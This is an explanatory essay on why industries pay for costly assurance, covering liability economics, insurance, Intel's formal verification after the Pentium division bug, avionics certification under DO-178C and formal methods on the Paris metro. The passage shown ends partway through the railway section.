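# What makes industries pay for expensive assurance, and whether AI labs face those pressures

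## What assurance costs and why a firm would pay for it

Assurance is both the evidence that justifies confidence in a claim about a system and the work of producing that evidence. The claim might be that a wing will carry its load or that a company holds the cash it reports. Some industries buy far more assurance than others, and economists and lawyers have studied why for decades, mostly through accident law, insurance and product quality. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

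The computing industry contains both extremes. Intel's engineers have mathematically proved the calculating circuits correct in virtually all Core and Atom processors of the past two decades. Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022), in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*, explain that errors in these circuits tend to be "customer visible and un-patchable". Intel had learned this at some expense from the Pentium division bug of 1994. David Russinoff did similar work on arithmetic units at AMD, according to *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026). Software sellers mostly offer little assurance. Hillman and Barakat, in *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, sampled sellers' websites and licences and found that virtually all of the sellers promised quality on the website but disclaimed the promise in the licence.

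The contrast is easy to exaggerate. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* reports that around 30–35% of chip designs use mathematical proof, and about half of that use consists of ready-made checks that need little expertise. But chip makers still spend heavily on checking of all kinds. The 604 engineers who answered Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reported that checking takes roughly half of project time.

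### Terms

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, which someone can check the system against. Wayne uses sorting as an example in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*. A list of integers *l* is in ascending order if, for any two positions *i* < *j*, *l*[*i*] ≤ *l*[*j*]. A program that always returned an empty list would meet this condition, so a full specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

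Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a design or program meets its specification. Intel's engineers do it by simulating a circuit with symbols such as *a* and *b* as inputs, where an ordinary test would use 0s and 1s. The simulator works out each output as a logical expression in those symbols. If the expression matches the specification, the circuit is correct for every possible input. Nobody could test every input to a circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers, because they can form 2¹²⁸ different pairs.

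A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A chemical plant operator might argue that a tank will not burst because either of two independent valves can relieve the pressure, and attach test records for both. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product or process meets a standard, as when an aviation authority approves the design of a new airliner. In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information examines a firm's claims and practices. Accountants do this when they compare a company's published profit with its contracts and bank records.

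Each of these covers only what someone thought to write down. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that passed every proof but can still fail when hardware, firmware and power management interact in ways no one specified.

### The price

Proving code correct is expensive. Wayne cites a Microsoft project, IronFleet, whose researchers wrote 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. That was in 2015 and the tools have improved since, but Wayne's larger point is that going from 90% correct to 99% is much cheaper than going from 99% to 100%. Code review with careful documentation can bring a program below one bug per thousand lines without any proof.

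The cost is also hard to predict. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an engineer at the company, which does formal verification for clients, recalls proving part of Amazon's cryptographic library correct for certain fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two jobs looked almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. Most of the benefit also comes only once the main theorem is proved, so a modest budget may buy a client only some definitions.

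### The pressures on a firm

Why would anyone pay, then? The reasons that recur across industries are these:

- The firm's own cost of failure. A chip maker that ships a faulty circuit cannot patch it and may have to replace the chips.
- Permission to operate. The law may forbid a firm to sell or run its product until an authority has approved it.
- Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.
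- Insurers, who can charge a careful firm less, or refuse to cover a careless one.
- Buyers, who may write assurance into their contracts or purchasing rules.
- The firm's own reputation with the people it trades with.
- The reputation of its industry, since an accident at one company can turn the public and the regulators against all of them.

An industry can face one of these pressures and still lack effective assurance. The pressure may be too weak to change what firms spend, or it may be strong but lead them to pay for assurance that does not work.

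### A rule for when a firm pays

Roughly, a firm buys assurance when

cost of assurance < (fall in the probability of failure × loss the firm itself bears) + profit that depends on being assured.

Suppose assurance costs $50m and cuts the chance of a $1bn harm from 10% to 2%. This reduces expected harm by $80m (8% of $1bn), so the assurance is worth buying for society as a whole, but not necessarily for every firm.

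| The firm | What the assurance is worth to it | Does it pay $50m? |
|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss | 8% of $1bn = $80m | Yes |
| Bears 30% of the loss | 8% of $300m = $24m | No |
| Owes the whole loss but has only $400m in assets | 8% of $400m = $32m | No |
| Would lose $200m of profit without a certificate | At least $200m | Yes, whatever its liability |

For the firm that bears 30% of the harm, the other 70% is an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than the firm and its customers and that the firm does not pay for. A firm's share can fall below the break-even level, 62.5% in this example, because the law does not count the harm, because victims cannot show who caused it, or because they never sue. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation. The chance that a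 firm escapes suit and its inability to pay both favour regulation. The other two are administrative cost and whether the authorities or the firms know more about the risk.

The firm that needs a certificate is the most certain buyer in the table but in one respect the least reassuring, because its $200m depends on the certificate, while at most $80m depends on the fall in risk. If a $5m inspection that left the risk unchanged would satisfy the certifier, the firm would do better to buy that. Galois has seen something similar among makers of high-assurance systems. One had no interest in a technology for greater correctness, because reliability neither won nor lost it sales. But it cared a great deal about compliance testing, a grinding manual process involving millions of tests, because it could not sell the product without that testing.

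### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they do

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create a $100,000 liability exactly like one that would create a $30,000 liability, since either would take everything they have. An electricity company with $100m in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even though it would not have built the plant if it had faced the whole loss. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

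In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care *x*, measured by its cost, and the probability of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises. The best level for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *L* is the harm. At that level, the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. A firm that is indifferent to risk and has assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, so it takes less care.

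How much sooner depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so in the example it would buy the assurance only if 8% of its assets exceeded $50m, which requires assets of more than $625m. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took the care the law requires pays nothing. If courts counted the assurance as required care, skipping it would give the firm an expected loss of 10% of its assets and buying it would remove that loss entirely, so firms with more than $500m would buy it. For this reason, Shavell concludes that judgment-proofness reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability.

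Trout (2025), who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, discusses some complications in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and applies the analysis to AI labs. A court can't take money that a firm has already spent on safety, which makes care slightly cheaper for a firm near its limit. The effect is small for unlikely disasters. It is worth about $1m to the $400m firm above, which still refuses to buy the assurance. More importantly, the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If those profits are worth $600m today, the same firm has $1bn at stake and buys the assurance. But Trout also reports a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that fears bankruptcy from poor sales more than from a lawsuit takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. Spending the $50m on assurance would make such a firm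 more likely to go bankrupt.

### What insurance changes

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to insure voluntarily. Shavell points out that if the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards losses they would never have had to pay. But a law can require firms to insure, and this can make assurance worth buying. For the $400m firm, a fairly priced $1bn policy costs $100m without the assurance and $20m with it. The firm spends the $50m on assurance because it saves $80m on the premium.

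All of this depends on the insurer being able to tell careful firms from careless ones. If it can't, it charges both the same premium, and a fully insured firm gains nothing from being careful. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell notes that an insurer can cheaply verify that safety devices are installed, but may be unable to judge how well a nuclear plant's operators are trained. Insurance should therefore encourage firms to install the devices, but could well make the training worse.

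Trout builds a general framework on this trade-off. Insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates, which is possible only where something was already distorting the firm's incentives. Besides adjusting premiums, an insurer can leave part of each loss with the firm, monitor it, impose a safety code, pay for safety research or decline the business. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of judgment-proofness, one of which also finds that compulsory insurance can improve matters. An expected government rescue makes matters worse, because it acts as free insurance without inspections.

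### Customers and strangers

Besides any damages a court might award, a firm can lose revenue, depending on who gets hurt. Customers who expect a product to harm them will pay less for it or buy another, so the maker loses money even if nobody sues. People who live downwind of a factory aren't protected in this way, because they aren't its customers. Trout calls harm to customers a product accident and harm to other people a non-product accident, and argues from the economic literature that liability matters much more for non-product accidents. Even customers are only partly protected by the market. The harder it is for them to judge a product's safety, the further the maker's care tends to fall below the efficient level.

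Share prices support this distinction. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) studied penalties that British financial regulators announced between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators then published nothing until a case was over, and they announced the fine at the same time, which makes the market's reaction unusually easy to isolate. When the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the reputational loss to shareholders was nearly nine times the fine. Share prices did not react when it had hurt third parties, as with money laundering.

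The pattern is the same for pollution. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies which broke environmental law lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, so little or none of the loss was reputational. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on newer data and found no significant reputational loss on average. These studies cover fines and violations, and the British one rests on only about forty cases after exclusions. A disaster on the scale of a reactor meltdown might well frighten off customers it had not harmed. For ordinary harm to strangers, though, nearly all of the loss in the rule has to come from the law.

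An industry's shared reputation gives each firm less incentive to prevent accidents than the industry's total losses would justify. Suppose that an accident at any one of five firms would cost each of them $200m in lost business. The firm that could prevent it would consider its own $200m loss but not the $800m its rivals would lose. Rivals can sometimes solve this problem by acting together, or an outsider with a stake in all of them can solve it. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, though Trout regards such cooperation among insurers as the exception.

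Trout expects insurers to do the most good where rare, very large accidents would hurt strangers. Firms get plenty of practice estimating small, frequent harms, but not catastrophes. The rule above is also least reliable for predicting how firms handle catastrophes.

### Where the rule misleads

This calculation assumes that managers know the odds. People tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and Trout cites research that finds such biases in company managers too. A manager who puts the chance of the $1bn harm at 1% will value prevention at no more than $10m, and so will refuse to pay $50m for assurance even if the firm would bear the whole loss. Older industries that have lived through catastrophes tend to judge these risks better. Short tenure can also discourage executives from paying for assurance. If the $80m of avoided loss is spread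 evenly over twenty years, only $16m of it falls within the four years that an executive might hold the post, while the whole cost comes at the start.

A firm also compares assurance with cheaper ways to reduce the same risk. If $5m of extra testing would cut the risk from 10% to 3%, the expensive method would remove only one more percentage point, which is worth $10m. Galois finds that many prospective clients for proof are in this position, and some have hardly any tests. Clients also struggle to tell how much risk a proof removes. The list of technical caveats gets shorter as it passes from the engineers to the chief technology officer, and by the time it reaches the publicity department, the system is described as having no bugs.

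Finally, the rule assumes that a firm can buy the assurance it wants. Intel can prove a multiplier correct because arithmetic has an exact specification. Wayne gives the counterexample of a program that should tell parks from birds. Anyone can explain the task with a few pictures, but specifying it formally would mean formalising human concepts, and without a specification there is nothing to prove the program against. More money from one buyer may not help, because the missing piece is research, which the buyer would have to pay for up front and competitors could often copy. Galois notes that the best-known verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, began as research projects on research funding.

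## Microprocessors: formal verification without a regulator

No regulator checks a processor's arithmetic before the chip goes on sale, but Intel still proves its arithmetic circuits correct. Two of its engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), trace the company's focus on this work to an embarrassing bug in 1994.

### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium, released in 1993, divided numbers faster than Intel's previous processor because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one. Long division involves guessing each digit, and the Pentium took its guesses from a table of 2,048 entries on the chip. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries in all, 11 of them harmless. Intel had blamed a script that omitted entries when copying the table to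 the chip. Shirriff suspects a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end, because the missing entries are exactly where such a mistake would put them.

Only about one in nine billion random divisions hit a bad entry. When one did, the error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, though it could be as early as the fourth. Time's *When the Chips Are Down* printed an example that any owner could try. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835, but a flawed Pentium gave 4,195,579.

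Intel found the problem in its own tests around May 1994. It corrected the design for later chips but didn't tell its customers. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor working on prime numbers, found that three Pentium computers got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong while his older machines got it right. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed computer magazines and other contacts, and a trade paper ran the story on 7 November. Intel then said that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years by its calculation, and offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy.

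On 12 December IBM, the world's largest computer maker, stopped shipping Pentium machines. IBM (1994) accepted Intel's description of the flaw, but its own tests indicated that someone who recalculated spreadsheets for 15 minutes a day could get an error every 24 days, about 400,000 times as often as Intel had estimated. A customer with 500 Pentiums might see 20 errors a day. *Computers* (Hill, 1995), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that IBM was about to start selling a rival processor and that most analysts thought it had overstated the problem. Intel repeated that day that it had no plans for a recall (*IBM Halts Pentium Pc Shipments*, The Seattle Times, 1994). Eight days later it offered a free replacement to any owner who asked, at any time during the life of the computer, and it later took a $475m charge against its earnings.

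### Why Intel gave in

Intel had not changed its mind about the risk. In the company's announcement (Intel, 1994), chief executive Andrew Grove maintained that most people didn't need a new chip, but he wanted "there to be no doubt that we stand behind this product". Intel insiders told the Los Angeles Times that angry emails and tens of thousands of phone calls had played a key role in the decision (*Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*). Hill gives more weight to IBM, because Intel believed the anger had begun to fade before IBM acted. Few large companies followed IBM. The Moscow Times' *Computer Industry Split Over Controversial Chip* reported that Microsoft and Gateway, the top seller of Pentium computers, both defended the chip. But Intel had recently spent heavily advertising its brand to the public, and Microprocessor Report's *Intel, AMD End Legal Feud* (1995)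 concluded that the company gave in once it saw that the issue was "image, not statistics".

The bug was also unusually easy to demonstrate because the same division failed every time. A Pentium engineer quoted by Shirriff thought this explained much of the outcry. Customers could produce the error themselves, which made it hard for Intel to tell them they would never see it. An earlier Intel processor, the 386, had a multiplication fault that came and went with temperature and voltage. Intel sold those chips with a label restricting them to older, 16-bit software, and after some bad press people forgot about the fault.

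Intel also could not repair a Pentium it had sold. Software companies could work around the error in their own programs, but a full fix required a new chip because the microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip's circuits, was stored in permanent memory.

The law played a smaller part. No regulator ordered a recall, and no court had forced Intel to replace anything before it offered to. Customers sued, alleging false advertising, breach of warranty and negligence. Tech Monitor reported that other lawsuits mainly alleged securities fraud, and that Connecticut's attorney general warned Intel that it might have broken the state's unfair trade law. The threat of litigation may have added to the pressure, but neither Hill nor the Los Angeles Times lists it among the reasons for Intel's reversal. A court approved a settlement of the customers' case in June 1995, six months after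 the replacement offer. In *Intel Pentium Processors*, Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that negotiated the settlement, values it at about $1bn, roughly twice the charge that Intel took for the whole affair.

### How much the bug explains

Intel's $475m loss does not by itself explain why the company started proving its chips correct. *Chips with Confidence*, by Intel engineer O'Leary (2016), shows that Intel was already helping to fund academic research on the methods between 1990 and 1994. Much of the loss also came from how Intel handled the bug. Hill estimated that only 1–3% of consumers and about a quarter of corporate owners asked for a new chip, and that Intel could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars by offering replacements at once. About half of the charge was for 1.5 million flawed chips still in stock. Managers could reasonably have concluded that they needed to improve customer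 relations rather than engineering.

They could even have concluded that the bug had done them no harm. The charge equalled 43% of the $1,111m that Intel's *10-K* reports for research and development in 1994. Profit in the last quarter of that year fell to $372m from $594m a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *'Minor' Chip Flaw*, but revenue rose by 35%, and Pentium shipments doubled from the quarter before. In early 1995 revenue was still a third higher than a year earlier. Robert Colwell, who designed Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, thought the affair might have been a net benefit because it made the Pentium famous and showed that Intel would back its brand. Shirriff notes that industry writers agreed.

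Intel did start doing the research itself, setting up a formal verification group in early 1995, within months of the recall. The group first proved properties of separate blocks of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit, the part that handles fractions and very large or small numbers. In 1997 another arithmetic bug came to light in that processor, and by the end of 1998 the group had verified the whole unit. Intel began using formal verification regularly in product development in 1999. The bug behind the recall seems to have given Intel a reason to bring existing research in-house and pay for the years of work it still needed, but without that research Intel would have had no method to develop.

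The potential cost of another bug probably mattered more than the cost of the last one. O'Leary cites a 2003 analysis that found a similar bug could by then cost Intel $12bn, because it was selling so many more chips. This is the relevant figure for the cost rule in the previous section, and goodwill from a generous recall would be unlikely to offset it.

Intel also found a cheaper way to limit such losses. The Pentium Pro had a small memory that could hold up to 60 replacement microinstructions, so a computer could load a patch each time it started. Engineers had added this feature for debugging, but after the division bug Intel realised it could also fix chips already in customers' hands. A company has less reason to pay for proof when it can patch errors later. Intel concentrated its proofs on arithmetic circuits, where errors are hard to patch.

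### Simulating with symbols

Some processor instructions combine two 80-bit numbers, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs of inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A chip that tried one pair per cycle at 2.66GHz, the launch speed of Intel's Core i7, would need more than 10³¹ years to try them all. Most testing also has to happen before the chip exists, on a simulation of the design, and a simulation of the entire Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second. At that speed a single simulator would take about 95 years to try nine billion divisions, even at one division per cycle, so random testing can easily miss a bug as rare as the Pentium's.

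Symbolic simulation, with letters as inputs instead of numbers, avoids this problem. Take a circuit that adds two bits, *p* and *q*, and produces a sum bit and a carry bit. An ordinary simulator needs four runs to cover every case. A symbolic simulator needs one, and returns two expressions:

carry = *p* AND *q*

sum = (*p* AND NOT *q*) OR (*q* AND NOT *p*)

The tool compares these expressions with the specification by storing each one as a binary decision diagram, a kind of graph. If the variables always appear in the same order, two expressions that agree on every input produce the same graph, which makes them easy to compare.

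The difficulty is that the graphs can become too large to handle. One remedy is to replace signals that shouldn't matter with an X, meaning "unknown". If the output is still correct, it is correct whatever those signals were. Multiplication needs more than this, so engineers break it into stages. O'Leary gives the example of a circuit that calculates *A* × *B* + *C*:

1. The circuit rewrites *B* as a series of small digits *b*ₙ, so that *B* = Σ *b*ₙ2ᵏⁿ, where *k* is the number of places by which each digit is shifted from the last.
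2. It multiplies *A* by each digit to get the partial products *P*ₙ = *A* × *b*ₙ.
3. It shifts the partial products into place and adds them, giving *P* = Σ *P*ₙ2ᵏⁿ.
4. It adds *C* to give the result, *R* = *P* + *C*.

Symbolic simulation checks the circuitry for each stage. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, then combines the results to prove that *R* = Σ(*A* × *b*ₙ)2ᵏⁿ + *C* = *A* × *B* + *C*. This last step rules out errors in how the stages fit together.

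### Replacing tests with proofs

For its first decade the programme mostly added proofs to designs that other engineers were also testing in full. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how, for the Core i7, Intel instead made proof the main check on the processor's execution cluster, the component that carries out the calculations for every instruction. The cluster implements over 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations that make up each program instruction. The team tested early versions of the design but dropped the most laborious kind of testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and try to produce them all with random inputs.

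Between five and eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about twenty person-years. A new processor took over 500 engineers two to three years, so the proofs accounted for at most 2% of the labour. The proof team was about as large as a normal testing team, or perhaps slightly larger. It reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week, because other engineers kept changing the design.

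Three bugs reached the manufactured chip, and Intel had to fix them before full production. Tests on a simulation of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed.

| Bug | Found in | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong signal when the chip stored negative infinity in certain cases | Manufactured chip | The specification left this condition open |
| Two threads sent out their 64-bit mode settings at once, and the chip recorded one setting for both | Manufactured chip | The team had not yet verified this logic |
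| The wrong type of fault for certain memory loads | Manufactured chip | The circuit followed its protocol with the memory unit, but the protocol was wrong |
| A warning of lost precision when the result was exact | Simulation | The design and the specification had both inherited the same outdated material |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the next comparison | Simulation | The team had not yet verified this logic |

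Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses to incorrect specifications, two to unfinished work, and none to a failure of the proof method. Three bugs from the execution cluster reached silicon, the fewest from any cluster of the processor. However, they were Intel employees assessing their own project, and the execution cluster suits symbolic simulation better than most parts of a processor because calculations pass through it in fairly self-contained sequences. Even there, to verify the control logic, engineers had to find a set of about 800 conditions that always hold while the chip runs, a skill the paper calls "something of a black art".

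The cost comparison is probably the main reason proof lasted at Intel. Proof started to pay for itself when it replaced tests. When a company adds proof on top of full testing, the tests find most bugs first and get most of the credit. A small proof effort then finds nothing new, and a large one finds a few obscure bugs at great expense. Proving half of a component doesn't halve the testing either, because testers rely on covering the whole design to happen on problems nobody thought of.

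This was possible only because Intel had already spent a decade on formal verification. The Core i7 team inherited code and standard strategies from earlier projects, and the twenty person-years don't include the work of developing them. Kaivola and colleagues find that proof takes effort comparable to thorough testing only where engineers don't have to solve research problems. O'Leary makes a similar point about later processors, many of whose proofs derive from those for the Pentium 4. A company that sells a new version of much the same product every year or two can spread the cost of a proof over many generations, so the cost of redoing the proof matters most.

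Symbolic simulation was still Intel's main method of proof for the execution cluster in 2021, but by then Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses revealed in 2018 that let attackers extract secret data from processors, had exposed a gap. Bar Kama and Kaivola reviewed about 2,000 microinstructions and found that the specification left the results of 10.6% wholly or partly undefined, as with division by zero. Nobody had checked what data the chip output in these cases. Since every symbol in a symbolic simulation has a name, the engineers could see which inputs had reached each output even without a specification. In six to eight weeks they found several previously unknown ways in which data might leak.

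### Chip checking in 2026

The pressure on chip makers hasn't eased. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a survey the company ran with Wilson Research Group. Only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. Most projects were behind schedule, even though about half of project time went to verification.

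Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if chip makers worry about these numbers. The survey also had only 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. People who design processors and AI accelerators were particularly well represented. Siemens recruited participants in the same way in 2024 and 2026, so those two years are comparable, but it warns against direct comparison with earlier surveys. It draws no conclusion about what caused the fall.

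A failed first version of a chip seldom harms a customer. The maker finds the fault, corrects the design and pays to manufacture it again, so it bears most of the cost and has a strong incentive to avoid such failures. Heavy spending on verification has not eliminated them. Logic errors are still a major cause, but survey respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing and security. Arithmetic has an exact specification, while for most other functions, O'Leary notes, engineers have only English text, tables and diagrams to describe what the chip should do.

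## Aircraft and railways: no approval, no service

Intel decides for itself when a processor is ready to sell, but an aircraft maker must first get a government authority's approval. Until then, its years of development spending earn nothing. Automatic metros also need approval before they can carry passengers. Both industries therefore spend heavily on assurance, though for a long time they paid for different kinds.

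### How an airliner gets approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve each new airliner design through type certification. Every aircraft built to that design needs its own certificate to show that it matches. *Formal Methods in Aerospace* (Wiels) describes certification as a negotiation that lasts throughout development. The maker and the authority start from published standards and agree on special points for the particular aircraft. The maker therefore knows early on what evidence the authority will accept, and has a strong reason to produce exactly that evidence.

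The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in late 2011. The maker works out what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Lines of code per person per day (DO-178B) |
|---|---|---|---|
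| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may crash | 71 | 3–12 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 69 | 8–20 |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps injuries | 62 | 15–40 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 25–64 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | – |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but Level A is stricter about how developers meet them. Three demands account for much of the work.

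Traceability means that engineers can follow every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They write high-level requirements for what the software should do, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that at Airbus, each low-level requirement applies to a part of the design that becomes one module or function.

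Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. At Level A this applies to 30 of the 71 objectives.

Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that engineers first run tests based on the requirements, then find the code those tests missed and write more tests to reach it. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

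Suppose a program lets the engines reverse their thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the levers back. Two tests could satisfy Level B, one with both conditions true and one with both false. These tests would miss the mistake if a programmer had written "or" instead of "and". Level A needs three tests: both conditions true, only the wheels on the ground, and only the levers back. A decision that joins ten conditions in this way needs eleven tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

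### What certification adds to the cost

The table's last column comes from a cost estimate published by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It implies that a line of Level A code takes five to eight times as much work as a line of Level D code. But the figures for Level A alone vary fourfold, and flight controls are probably harder to program than a maintenance log under any standard.

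In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, Hilderman (2014) gives a much lower figure, estimating that DO-178B raises costs by 20–40% and that DO-178C can raise them further. Hilderman works for Afuzion, a certification consultancy with an interest in making the standard look affordable. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline, and Afuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* uses good financial or consumer software, which already goes through a fair amount of testing.

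Figures for total spending on verification are easier to find. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reports that verification made up about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software at Airbus, or a little over twice everything else. Neither figure isolates the effect of the standard, because any sensible company would test flight software thoroughly even without one. Measuring that effect would require two teams to build the same system, one under the standard and one without it, and none of these estimates comes from such a comparison.

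The benefit is just as hard to measure. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, no deaths had resulted from software that failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but it doesn't show how many people would have died under a cheaper standard. It also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong.

### Letting proof replace tests

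DO-178B allowed formal verification, but mainly as an addition to testing. A company that proved a function correct still had to test it unless the authorities agreed to an alternative. Intel's experience suggests that this discourages companies from using proofs, since its own began to pay for themselves only when they replaced tests.

DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, that lets proof replace some tests. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists the members of the drafting group, who included engineers from Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault Aviation and officials from the FAA and EASA. Companies that already used proof therefore helped write the rules that gave them credit for it.

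The drafters had to find a substitute for structural coverage, which makes no sense without tests. Moy and Ledinot describe the four checks they chose:

1. Every requirement has a proof, and engineers have justified every assumption behind it, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
2. The requirements give an output for every possible input.
3. Each output depends only on the inputs that the design says it should.
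4. The program contains no code that serves no requirement. People have to check this by review, because no practical tool can find all such code.

A proof about source code also does not cover errors that a compiler introduces when it translates the code into machine code. The maker must therefore show that the translation preserved what the proof established, and must still test the finished program on real hardware.

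### What Airbus saved

Airbus has used proof in place of some tests of individual functions since 2002, nine years before DO-333 existed. It calls this unit proof, and at first needed a special agreement with the authorities to use it. Airbus has used unit proof on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract. The contract for a function that limits rudder movement might require an output between −30 and 30 for any input between −100 and 100. A programmer then writes the function, and a proof tool tries to show that the code meets the contract for every permitted input. The tool can run again each time someone changes the code.

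Airbus also uses formal tools to check properties that are hard to test. A test can measure how long a program took, but it can't show whether another input would take longer. A tool called aiT calculates an upper limit on the running time from the program and a model of the processor. Another, Astrée, checks for errors such as division by zero or numbers too large to store. Souyris and colleagues report that Astrée could analyse 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms, once researchers had tailored it to the kind of control program Airbus writes.

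Moy and Ledinot say unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mostly because it made maintenance easier. They don't say how much less, and one of their co-authors worked at Airbus. They do give figures for Dassault, where Ledinot worked. Its engineers used proof to check that abnormal inputs could not break certain assumptions in the flight controls of its Falcon jets. A specialist needed about a month to set up the analysis, as long as doing one check by hand. Dassault therefore saved no work on the first release, but about a person-month on each later one.

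Airbus later aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues, most of them Airbus employees, reported in 2018 that it had not met this target. They were confident of a 50% gain on the first two projects but had no definite measurements. Their optimism rested partly on a small example, in which unit proof could cover about 90% of the code and about 90% of the proofs ran automatically. By January 2020, according to *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2020), Airbus treated unit tests as the back-up for functions it could not prove.

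Most avionics developers had not gone this far. Brahmi and colleagues noted that the industry still relied mainly on informal designs and handwritten tests, even though the new rules had been in place for more than six years.

### Why a metro operator asked for proof

In Paris, the demand for proof came from a customer, RATP, the public company that runs the metro. In 1977 it began work on SACEM, a computer system to control train speeds on the busy RER A commuter line. The aim was to fit in 25% more traffic without making the line less safe. As the opening approached, people worried about the software, and RATP brought in Jean-Raymond Abrial, a computer scientist, to help describe the existing code mathematically and check it. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that this work found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the system entered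 service in 1989.

The next project, Line 14, was more ambitious. It would have no drivers, so that trains could run closer together and carry more passengers without expensive new tunnels or longer platforms. The driverless Line D in Lyon was a discouraging precedent, since it had budget and schedule problems and was not complete until 1992 (Atelier B, 2021). RATP chose the B method, which Abrial had developed for building software and its proof together.

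No tool for the method was ready for a project of this size, so RATP joined the French national railway and a public research institute in a five-year, €3m programme to turn a prototype into one. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) says that one person at RATP made the initial decision to fund it. RATP then had to convince itself that the tool was sound, so it hired outside experts to examine the theorem prover, built a second prover to check the first one's rules, and set up a committee to prove the remaining rules by hand.

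### From a rule to a program

In the B method, engineers start with a short mathematical description of what the software must do and add detail in stages until they have a program. At each stage, they prove that the new version still meets the requirements of the previous one. A much simplified system for train doors shows how this works.

1. The engineers write down a rule that must always hold: doors = open ⇒ speed = 0. In words, if the doors are open, the train is standing still.
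2. They describe each operation and the conditions for it. The doors may open only if speed = 0, and the train may set off only if doors = closed.
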